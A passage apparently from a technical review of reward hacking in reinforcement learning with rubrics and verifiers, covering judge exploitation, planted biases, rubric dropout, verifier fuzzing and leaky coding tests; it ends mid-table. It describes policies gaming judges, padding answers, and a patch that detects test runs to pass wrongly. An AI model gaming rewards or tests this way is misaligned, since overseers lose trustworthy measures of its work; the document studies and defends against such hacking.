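*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a remedy called SERA. The policy splits a task into subtasks and delegates each one to a copy of itself. Before the copy starts, the policy writes a rubric for the subtask. The rubric then stays fixed, so the policy can't fit the criteria to the attempt. Afterwards, the policy scores the attempt against the rubric, and this score is the copy's reward.

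The rubric writer gets a different reward. The system makes several attempts at the same subtask, and a program or an outside judge labels each one as a success or a failure. For every pair in which attempt i succeeded and attempt j failed, the loss is

max(0, δ − s_i + s_j)

where s_i and s_j are the rubric scores and δ is a required margin. With a margin of 0.2, a success that scores 0.6 and a failure that scores 0.7 give a loss of 0.3. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the loss is zero. Making the rubric easier raises both scores and leaves the loss unchanged, so the writer gains nothing from it.

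Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model in two text-based environments. In TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game where a program checks each subtask, success was 72.3% with rewards from an untrained rubric writer and 74.8% with rewards from a trained one. In TextWorld-Sync, which requires agents to coordinate, training the rubric writer raised success from 51.1% to 60.3%. Adding a reward for rubrics that spread the scores of different attempts cut success on TextCraft-Synth to 65.8%. Reversing the ranking leaves the spread unchanged, so a rubric can earn that reward while scoring failures above successes. RACE and EvoRubric also reward separation, so their other safeguards matter more.

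The remedy has limits. In TextWorld-Sync, a language-model judge determined the "verified" outcomes of subtasks, so the writer could learn the judge's errors. The policy still scores its own attempts, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that those scores could drift from real success. Above all, the method needs attempts that somebody can label as successes or failures, and these are hard to get for the open-ended tasks where developers most need rubrics.

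### Errors by the judge

A policy can exploit a rubric it didn't help write. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI distinguish two ways this happens. In verifier failure, the judge gives credit for a criterion the response doesn't meet. In rubric-design failure, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions with fixed rubrics. One run in each field used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training, and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but only for measurement. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

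Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for newly credited criteria, which the training judge accepted now but had not accepted at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N

N is 1 if the judge newly credits the criterion, and J is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. If the judge newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

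| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, where the rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

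The rate covers only new credits, so 65% doesn't mean the judge was wrong about 65% of everything it credited. The rate can also rise without the policy learning a new way to exploit the judge, because the policy writes a new response at each checkpoint and some criteria gain credit by chance. Once real improvement slows, these chance credits make up a larger share of new credits.

HealthBench scores provide separate evidence that the policy got worse. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25% of the earlier gain, though it is 19% when calculated from their scores. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

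#### Three types of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. The third criterion in the table is from their paper, and the other examples are invented.

| Type | Share of cases | Example criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Recommends rest and fluids | A response that recommends only rest |
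| Something implied but not stated | 34.6% | Explains why the drug is unsafe with alcohol | A warning against alcohol without a reason |
| The right topic but not the right claim | 29.4% | States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy | A general remark about blood changes in pregnancy |

The judge made the first type of mistake even though the grading instructions said to reject a criterion if any part was missing. Splitting a compound requirement into separate criteria should prevent many of these mistakes.

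The weak judge produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three types appeared in nearly the same proportions, which stayed stable throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are weaknesses of checking text against rubrics in general rather than of one model. That seems plausible, but language models also described and sorted the cases, which could make the two judges' mistakes look more alike than they were.

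A deletion test by Fan and Yoon shows that credit can depend only loosely on content. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the deletion removed only generic statements, the two graders kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. Some of the original responses probably never contained the required content, so the deletion changed little, but then they should not have earned credit in the first place.

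In response, Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three. Removing this scoring method and a related check on the whole answer lowered results by 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.59 on a dental benchmark.

#### How good is the reference panel?

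The panel consists of language models, so a unanimous rejection is strong evidence of a mistake but doesn't prove one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "met" and "not met" verdicts, so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
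|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

On this test, the strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so it is unclear which is right when they disagree. The 15–28% exploitation rates for the strong judge may therefore partly reflect errors by the panel. The weak judge was clearly worse, but by only four to six points. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. They agreed with the experts less often, so they probably share some errors, like the nine judges who were worth about two independent votes. The experts graded responses from older GPT-4 models, so the test doesn't show how well the panel judges a policy that has learned to exploit rubrics.

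### Faults that the rubric leaves out

The second problem is harder to fix with a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge and from the untrained model. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

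| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that criteria rewarding the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, had 90.2% of the weight, while those penalising errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. This imbalance is natural because a rubric writer can list the facts a good response should contain but can't list every false or irrelevant thing a bad one might add. In the sunburn example, Response B would still score 1 if it also listed four useless remedies.

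During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given question, responses that met more presence criteria tended to contain more factual claims and more false ones, but not a higher proportion of false claims. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it wrote more.

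These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether training on a rubric with more penalties would remove the problem. The judges without the rubric were also instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. This standard is reasonable, but it favours the untrained model, and human readers might have been less severe. On HealthBench questions, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

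The stronger judge reduced the damage. In GPT-5.4's scores alone, the overall rating in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the stronger judge and by 2.26 with the weaker one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. It measures how closely the policy's normal responses resemble those it writes when it can read the rubric.

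For each test question, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in view and without it. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

Δ = mean(ℓ_without rubric − ℓ_with rubric)

The gap is normally negative. If ℓ is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, Δ is −0.3. A value closer to zero means the policy has learned to write as if it had the rubric.

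This gives a useful target because the policy does much better when it can read the rubric. The untrained medical policy earned a panel reward of 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. So with the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

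The gap can't detect a badly designed rubric, because the rubric defines its target. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the last checkpoint, even though the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The gap is a signal to stop training on a judge's mistakes, but it doesn't measure faults that the rubric leaves out.

### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's biases a policy has found, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL, in which they plant the bias themselves. The reward is

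R = J + α × b

where J is an ordinary judge's score, b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs. The policy trains on R, while the researchers also track J.

They tried four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the layout on HealthBench, perhaps because those features were too rare there for the policy to find.

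Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking to the step when R has diverged from J and the feature has become common in high-scoring responses. They compare this starting point with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|
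| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner if the favored feature already tended to accompany good work, though six runs are too few to establish a general rule. One explanation is that training reinforces the feature along with the good work, so the policy produces it more often and earns the bonus more often. Self-praise accompanied poor work at first, which may have delayed its discovery by hundreds of steps. A short trial run could easily miss such a bias.

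Once the policy found a feature, its use usually spread quickly. The exception was the layout, which the model produced in only 66% of cases when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Hacking also damaged performance. The policy scored 31.7 on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, before training and 33.3 after training on VerInstruct without a bonus. With a bonus for self-praise, it scored 23.7. This damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses. The self-praising policy scored 10.5 there, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3.

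Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches the training logs for the start of hacking without access to J or b. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average, while monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Planted biases are easier to study than natural ones, since each run has one bias with a fixed bonus. The score J comes from a language model too, and may have biases that the testbed doesn't measure.

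### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a simple defence. At each training step, a program removes a random share of the criteria, keeps at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It uses the same criteria for every response in a group, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

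The idea is that a trick for one criterion no longer pays off reliably. Suppose one response leads its group by three points because of a single criterion with a weight of 3, and another leads by three points because of three criteria with a weight of 1 each. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, the variance of the lead is

f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k²

where δ_k is the response's lead on criterion k, here 1. With f at 0.5, both leads average 1.5 points, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first response and 0.87 for the second. The reward for the one-criterion trick is therefore noisier, which should make it slower to learn. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and not as an established explanation.

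Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested on two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, also graded the test responses. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The table gives the average scores from Claude between steps 400 and 600.

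| Policy size | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in eleven of the twelve comparisons and made no difference in the other, but it mostly slowed the decline and did little to raise the best score. In science, the 8B policy peaked at 67.5 without dropout and at 69.8 with 50% dropout, and by step 600 the scores had fallen to about 46 and 53. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a much higher score than continuing to step 600 with dropout. The method is therefore most useful to a developer who has no reliable signal for when to stop. Each setting had only one run, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

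Dropout works less well when criteria overlap. If two check for the same thing, 50% dropout removes both only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the same trick. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's scores for all three model sizes in both fields.

In medicine, drop rates from 20% to 50% matched or beat ordinary training, but 60% was slightly worse. Another method, which gives more weight to criteria on which the responses differ, scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting puts more pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. SERA's extra reward for spreading scores had a similar effect.

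Dropout also can't penalize faults that the rubric leaves out. Developers could combine it with the method in *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

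## Attacking the verifier before training

When the verifier is a program, a developer can attack it before training starts, because it takes very little compute to run and gives the same verdict every time. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) treats the reward as software and tests it by fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to see where it fails. Here the odd inputs are mostly wrong responses, and the verifier fails when it accepts one. Fuzzing therefore tests whether the code rewards the right responses, whereas the sandbox in the mathematics search checked only that the reward code ran safely.

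### Five stages and two rates

Ray's method needs no language model, because simple templates generate the responses. It has five stages:

1. Seed tasks: the developer writes questions with known answers, such as "What is 7 × 8?" with the answer 56.
2. Mutation: a program turns each question into many responses, for example one that contradicts itself, one without a marked final answer and one that writes a correct answer in an unusual form. Each response carries a label, correct or incorrect.
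3. Paired verdicts: a loose verifier and a strict one both score every response.
4. Logging: the program saves every verdict.
5. Analysis: a script calculates error rates from the saved logs.

Suppose the correct answer is 56 and one of the mutated responses is "56 looks right, but I get 54. Final answer: 54". A loose verifier that takes the first number in the response matches 56 to the answer key and gives a reward of 1. The strict verifier reads only what follows "Final answer:" and gives 0. The loose verifier also rejects the correct response "7 × 8 = 56. Final answer: 56", because the first number there is 7.

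Ray summarises the logs with two main rates:

false-positive rate = wrong responses accepted / all wrong responses

exploit-candidate rate = responses that the loose verifier accepts and the strict one rejects / all responses

Each mathematics run had 200 responses, of which 120 were wrong. The loose verifier accepted about 100 of the wrong ones, so the false-positive rate was about 0.83 and the exploit-candidate rate about 0.50. The exploit-candidate rate doesn't require labels, so a developer could also calculate it on real responses from a policy. But some candidates may not be exploits, because the two verifiers also disagree when the strict one rejects a correct response.

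### What each repair removed

Ray planted faults in three verifiers. The first checks mathematical answers. The second checks tool calls, which are requests to another program, such as a calendar, written in the JSON text format. Its faulty version checks only that the required fields are present. The third checks short Python programs and accepts any that print the expected text. Over ten runs, the average false-positive rates were 0.832 for mathematics, 0.869 for tool calls and 0.557 for code.

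Ray then added repairs one at a time and counted the wrong responses that still passed.

| Verifier | Before repair | After each repair, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 of 120 | Require a marked final answer: 28. Reject contradictory answers: 28. Tighten the numerical tolerance: 0 |
| Tool calls | 437 of 500 | Check the tool's name: 374. Check the values: 187. Reject extra fields: 124. Reject duplicate fields: 62. Allow nothing but the JSON: 0 |
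| Code | 55 of 100 | Require returned values instead of printed text: 26. Add hidden tests: 0. Check the function's name: 0. Add a time limit: 0 |

A simple rule requiring a marked final answer removed 72 of the 100 errors in mathematics. But these counts depend on the order in which Ray added the repairs. The check for contradictions might have removed many errors if Ray had added it first, and the last two repairs to the code verifier had no errors left to remove.

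All the tool calls and programs in these runs were wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would also have accepted none of them. The runs therefore can't show whether the repairs made those two verifiers too strict. A separate test used 20 programs, four of them correct. The strict verifier accepted all four and rejected the 16 wrong ones, while the faulty verifier accepted all 20.

### An error in math-verify, or a looser contract?

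Ray planted these faults, so they don't show how common such faults are in practice. Ray also replayed 100 mathematics responses through math-verify, the open-source library that the Collaborative Reward Model used to check accuracy. The library accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. All ten contained the right value but never marked it as the final answer.

Whether this is an error depends on what the verifier is supposed to accept. Ray's strict verifier requires a marked final answer and math-verify doesn't, so Ray describes the result as a mismatch between two contracts, not simply a bug. In training, what the verifier should accept depends on the instructions the policy receives. If they require a marked answer, a verifier that ignores the requirement rewards responses that break it, even if the library works as its developers intended. If the instructions don't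 require one, some of the ten responses may deserve credit.

A stricter alternative based on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, accepted none of the 60 wrong responses and all 40 correct ones, but it failed to parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for math-verify. A third library, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it couldn't parse any of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting a verifier's false-positive rate together with the number of responses it could parse.

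Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, treats contracts more systematically. A table lists the forms of answer each verifier is supposed to handle, and Xin counts a failure as a defect only if the answer takes one of those forms. Xin mainly tests for the opposite error, the rejection of correct answers, by rewriting correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning. Any rejection is then certainly a mistake, so no strict verifier is needed to confirm that the answers are correct.

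With its default settings, math-verify accepted 79.9% of these rewrites, compared with 53.8% under another setting. Under the default settings, 93% of the mistakes came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. In Ray's replay, the same library wrongly rejected none of the 40 correct responses, presumably because they didn't include such forms. Policies don't produce every form equally often, so Xin's percentages don't predict error rates in training.

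Xin also found a false positive that simple arithmetic questions would not reveal. A SymPy-based checker allowed a relative error of 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the correct value was 10,000 or more.

### How quickly search finds the gaps

Ray ran two small experiments on a fixed pool of response templates to test whether optimisation would exploit the planted faults. One used template search, which repeatedly samples templates, keeps those with high rewards and mutates them. The other used a very simple form of reinforcement learning, which stores a probability for each template and raises it when the template earns a reward. Ray measured correctness with the strict verifier, which influenced the search only in the runs that used it as the reward.

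| Task and method | Faulty verifier: reward | Faulty verifier: share correct | Strict verifier: reward and share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, template search | 0.967 | 0.154 | 0.762 |
| Mathematics, reinforcement learning | 0.972 | 0.169 | 0.906 |
| Tool calls, template search | 1.000 | 0.150 | 0.792 |
| Tool calls, reinforcement learning | 1.000 | 0.178 | 0.916 |

Both methods reached nearly the maximum reward with the faulty verifiers, but fewer than a fifth of the responses were correct. With the strict verifier, reward and correctness are equal by definition, because the same program measures both. The results are therefore best compared by the share of correct responses.

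Ray also counted how many attempts it took to find an exploit. For tool calls, two attempts were enough in 98 of 100 trials. Random choice would do about as well. If 86.9% of the templates fool the verifier, the chance that at least one of two randomly chosen templates does is 1 − 0.131², or 98.3%.

These experiments didn't train a language model, and the templates already contained the exploits. Many of the wrong mathematics responses also contain the correct number, which Ray took from the answer key. A policy doesn't have the key, so to exploit a verifier that reads the first number, it would have to produce the correct number itself and write it first. A policy that can do that can usually give the right answer too. The fault in the tool-call verifier is probably more dangerous, although the two false-positive rates are almost the same. It is much easier to exploit, since any values in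 the required fields will pass.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Training for coding agents uses much larger verifiers. A task usually consists of a real software project, a description of a bug and a set of hidden tests. The policy submits a patch (a change to the code) and earns the reward if the tests pass. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 such tasks, and collections like R2E-Gym and SWE-Gym supply similar tasks for training.

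*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack these tests. For each task, the model wrote patches that were meant to be wrong but pass, a program ran the project's tests on them, and the model tried again after reading the logs of its failures. In the first version of the paper, wrong patches passed the tests for 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One patch checked whether particular tests were running and changed its behaviour only then.

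That figure was too high, although Gupta and Joshi and Xin both cite it. In three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed were equivalent to the true fix, so the tests were right to accept them. The corrected figure is 11 of 49, or 22.4%. In three of those 11 tasks, Rajan labels every passing patch borderline, typically because it handles the reported case but differs from the true fix elsewhere. In the other eight, or 16% of the 49, the tests accepted a clearly wrong patch. All 14 tasks came from two software projects. With a stronger attacker, the share of tasks whose tests accepted a wrong patch rose to 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as on the tests.

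Rajan also tried to repair 11 tasks by having a language model write extra tests. A judge approved the new tests for ten of the tasks, but 61.9% of the repair tests rejected the true fix. One test required a function that encodes special characters to decode them. Discarding the faulty tests left three tasks repaired, and asking the model for replacements raised the number to nine. At least two of the nine are doubtful, because the new tests were supposed to block a patch that was a copy of the true fix, which no test can do while accepting the fix itself.

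Stronger tests can also reject valid solutions. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed before, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks first had to be revised or removed because they required behaviour specific to the reference patch.

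### Does repairing the tests improve the policy?

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what happens when a policy trains on weak tests, which Rajan's audit doesn't show. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. One group of policies earned rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about 105 different tests per task. The model, tasks and amount of training were the same for both groups, and Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

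Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This low-compute audit predicted quite well which tasks would reward such programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But policies trained on the larger set scored 0.20 percentage points higher on held-out tasks than those trained on the original tests, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely according to the analysis. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the policies didn't exploit them more as training went on.

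One likely reason is that these errors don't carry over between tasks. A wrong program that passes three weak tests for one task earns no reward on the next, while the word "python" in the arithmetic experiment fooled the verifier everywhere. Failing the larger set also doesn't prove that a program is wrong, since Zhang's review confirmed real mistakes in only about 48% of cases. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models or longer training might produce a bigger effect.

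Wrongly rejected patches may matter more than wrongly accepted ones. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. When either model suspected that a test was too strict, agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the bug report and ran the tests on it. By this method, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that rejected a correct fix. At least 26.1% of passing patches were wrong, each confirmed by a short program on which the patch broke behaviour shared by the original code and the true fix.

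In one task, the bug report called for a warning but didn't give its wording, and a hidden test required the exact sentence from the original project. All eight responses in one training group added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the sentence, and four others failed only because of their wording. GRPO therefore reinforced matching text that the policy had never been given.

They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on sets of 512 tasks. The original and audited sets matched in difficulty. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved over three seeds.

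| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited for tests that are too strict | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, plus tests against wrong patches | 62.6 | 57.3 |

The audit improved scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points over the original tasks. A common shortcut, replacing the tasks that the untrained model never solved, did not help on average. It removed many faulty tasks, but most of them had hardly affected training because every response to them scored zero.

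Adding tests against wrong patches made no detectable difference, but the new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so the scores might not show an improvement. Ray gives priority to false positives because they are more directly connected to reward hacking, but removing them brought little measurable benefit in these two experiments. A developer who tightens a verifier should at least check that it still accepts correct responses written in different ways.

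### What an audit before training misses

Fuzzing compares a verifier with its specification, so it can't find anything the specification leaves out. In an example from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a model had to answer a request and include exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed. Ray's paired test would find no fault, because a strict verifier for the same rule would also accept this response.

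Training on such checks raised the average share of satisfied constraints from 27.0% to 44.9% across five model settings, but a judge's rating of how well the responses answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a bonus based on the probability the original model assigns to a response given only the request. The reward is cancelled if this probability is too high, because a policy could otherwise earn the bonus by repeating phrases. With the bonus, constraint satisfaction rose less, to 34.6%, but the quality rating stayed about the same, at 4.59.

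An audit can also miss faults in the environment around the tests. *Avalon-M1* (2026) checked its training environments beforehand but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. In SWE-Gym, for example, the project's version history still contained the correct solution, where an agent could look it up.

Monitoring during training is therefore still necessary, but general-purpose monitors may miss many hacks. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, asked models to distinguish hacked coding sessions from honest ones. GPT-5.2, the best model they tested in January 2026, reached a macro-F1 of 63% when it could compare several sessions and 45% when it saw one at a time. A test aimed at a known loophole can be more direct. For the logic task in which policies listed labels instead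 of finding a rule, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* proposes scoring the same response again on a version of the problem with the same structure. A real rule should still hold on the new version, but a memorised list of labels should not.

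## Predicting the damage from a verifier's ranking errors

Fuzzing shows which wrong responses a verifier accepts, but not how much harm those errors will do in training. Zhang's audit of weak tests had the same limit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tries to predict the harm from measurements, most of which a developer can take before training. These include how often the verifier scores the worse of two responses higher, and whether its scores are too high or too low on average.

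Testing such a prediction requires the true reward of every response, which an answer key can't provide because it doesn't cover the reasoning. The researchers therefore chose a task in which a program can also check the reasoning.

### Reasons that a program can check

Access-control rules determine whether an AI agent may take an action, such as sending an email. The rules in the main experiment depend on ten features of a request, including the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. Each feature has only a few possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to work out the decision for every one.

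The policy is a language model that receives a request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A program then lists the features that the explanation cites.

To illustrate the check, suppose a rule blocks an email if the sender is an intern and the recipient is outside the company. A third feature, whether the sender has an earlier violation, has no effect. An intern with an earlier violation writes to an outside address, and the rule blocks the email.

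To test whether a set of features explains this decision, the program fixes those features and tries every value of the others. If it fixes the role and the recipient, the email stays blocked with or without an earlier violation, so these two features are sufficient. The role alone is not sufficient, because the rule allows an intern to write to a colleague. All three features together are also sufficient, but the earlier violation is unnecessary. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Some decisions have more than one. For example, when a manager writes to a colleague, the sender's role and the recipient's address are each enough to allow the email.

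The true reward combines precision P and recall R:

r* = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. R is the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers. The full reward also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

### Selection error and the signed gap

Four invented explanations of the blocked email all state the decision correctly. The sufficiency verifier holds the cited features fixed and scores each explanation by the share of possible cases in which the decision stays the same. The decision-only verifier checks only the stated decision. The harsh verifier gives half of the true reward.

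| Features cited | True reward | Sufficiency | Decision-only | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: role, recipient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B: role, recipient, earlier violation | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| C: role | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| D: earlier violation | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Selection error | | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Signed gap | | +0.07 | +0.38 | −0.31 |

The selection error is the share of response pairs with different true rewards in which the verifier scores the worse response higher. A tie counts as half an error. The four responses form six pairs. The sufficiency verifier ties A with B and ranks the other five pairs correctly, so its selection error is 0.5/6, or about 0.08. The decision-only verifier ties all six pairs, so its selection error is 0.5, the same as random guessing would give on average.

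The signed gap is the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward. A verifier is optimistic if this gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. The harsh verifier, which halves the true reward, is very pessimistic but ranks every pair correctly. GRPO's normalisation cancels the halving, so the advantages are the same as with the true reward.

The sufficiency verifier does worse with more features. Suppose a decision depends on three of ten features. An explanation that cites all ten gets the maximum sufficiency score, although its true reward is 0.46. One that cites only two of those three has a true reward of 0.80 but gets a lower sufficiency score.

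Both measures depend on which responses are in the test set. Without response B, the sufficiency verifier would rank the other three perfectly and have a selection error of zero. An audit can therefore measure a weakness only if the test set includes responses that exploit it.

### Seven faulty verifiers

The researchers built seven faulty verifiers, each with one part changed from the exact verifier. They audited most of the faulty verifiers on explanations of 60 requests. A program generated six types of explanation from templates: a complete minimal reason, half of such a reason, a list of every feature, the decision without reasons, a wrong decision, and irrelevant features only.

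| Verifier | Fault | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-only | Ignores the reasons | 0.504 |
| Sufficiency | Doesn't penalise unnecessary features | 0.208 |
| Recall-only | Measures recall but not precision | 0.132 |
| Noisy | Flips whether each feature counts as cited, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30% | 0.043, 0.143, 0.308 |
| Coarse | Can't tell related features apart | 0.030 or 0.048, depending on the group |
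| Outdated | Lacks one of the rules | 0.023 to 0.042 |
| Language-model judge | Uses Claude Haiku to list the cited features | Not in this audit |

An outdated verifier that lacked one rule gave the wrong decision on 10.1% of all requests, but its selection error was only 0.042. Counting wrong decisions would therefore make it look much worse than counting wrong rankings would.

Another audit used a sample of the rules from training and included the judge. The results below use its figures, which differ somewhat from those above.

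### What each verifier did in training

The policy was Qwen3-4B, already fine-tuned on example explanations. Its true reward started at 0.731, measured on 96 requests under rules it never trained on. Each run lasted 150 steps, with eight explanations per request and advantages calculated much as in GRPO. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two runs with different seeds.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps without a signal | Final true reward |
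|---|---|---|---|---|
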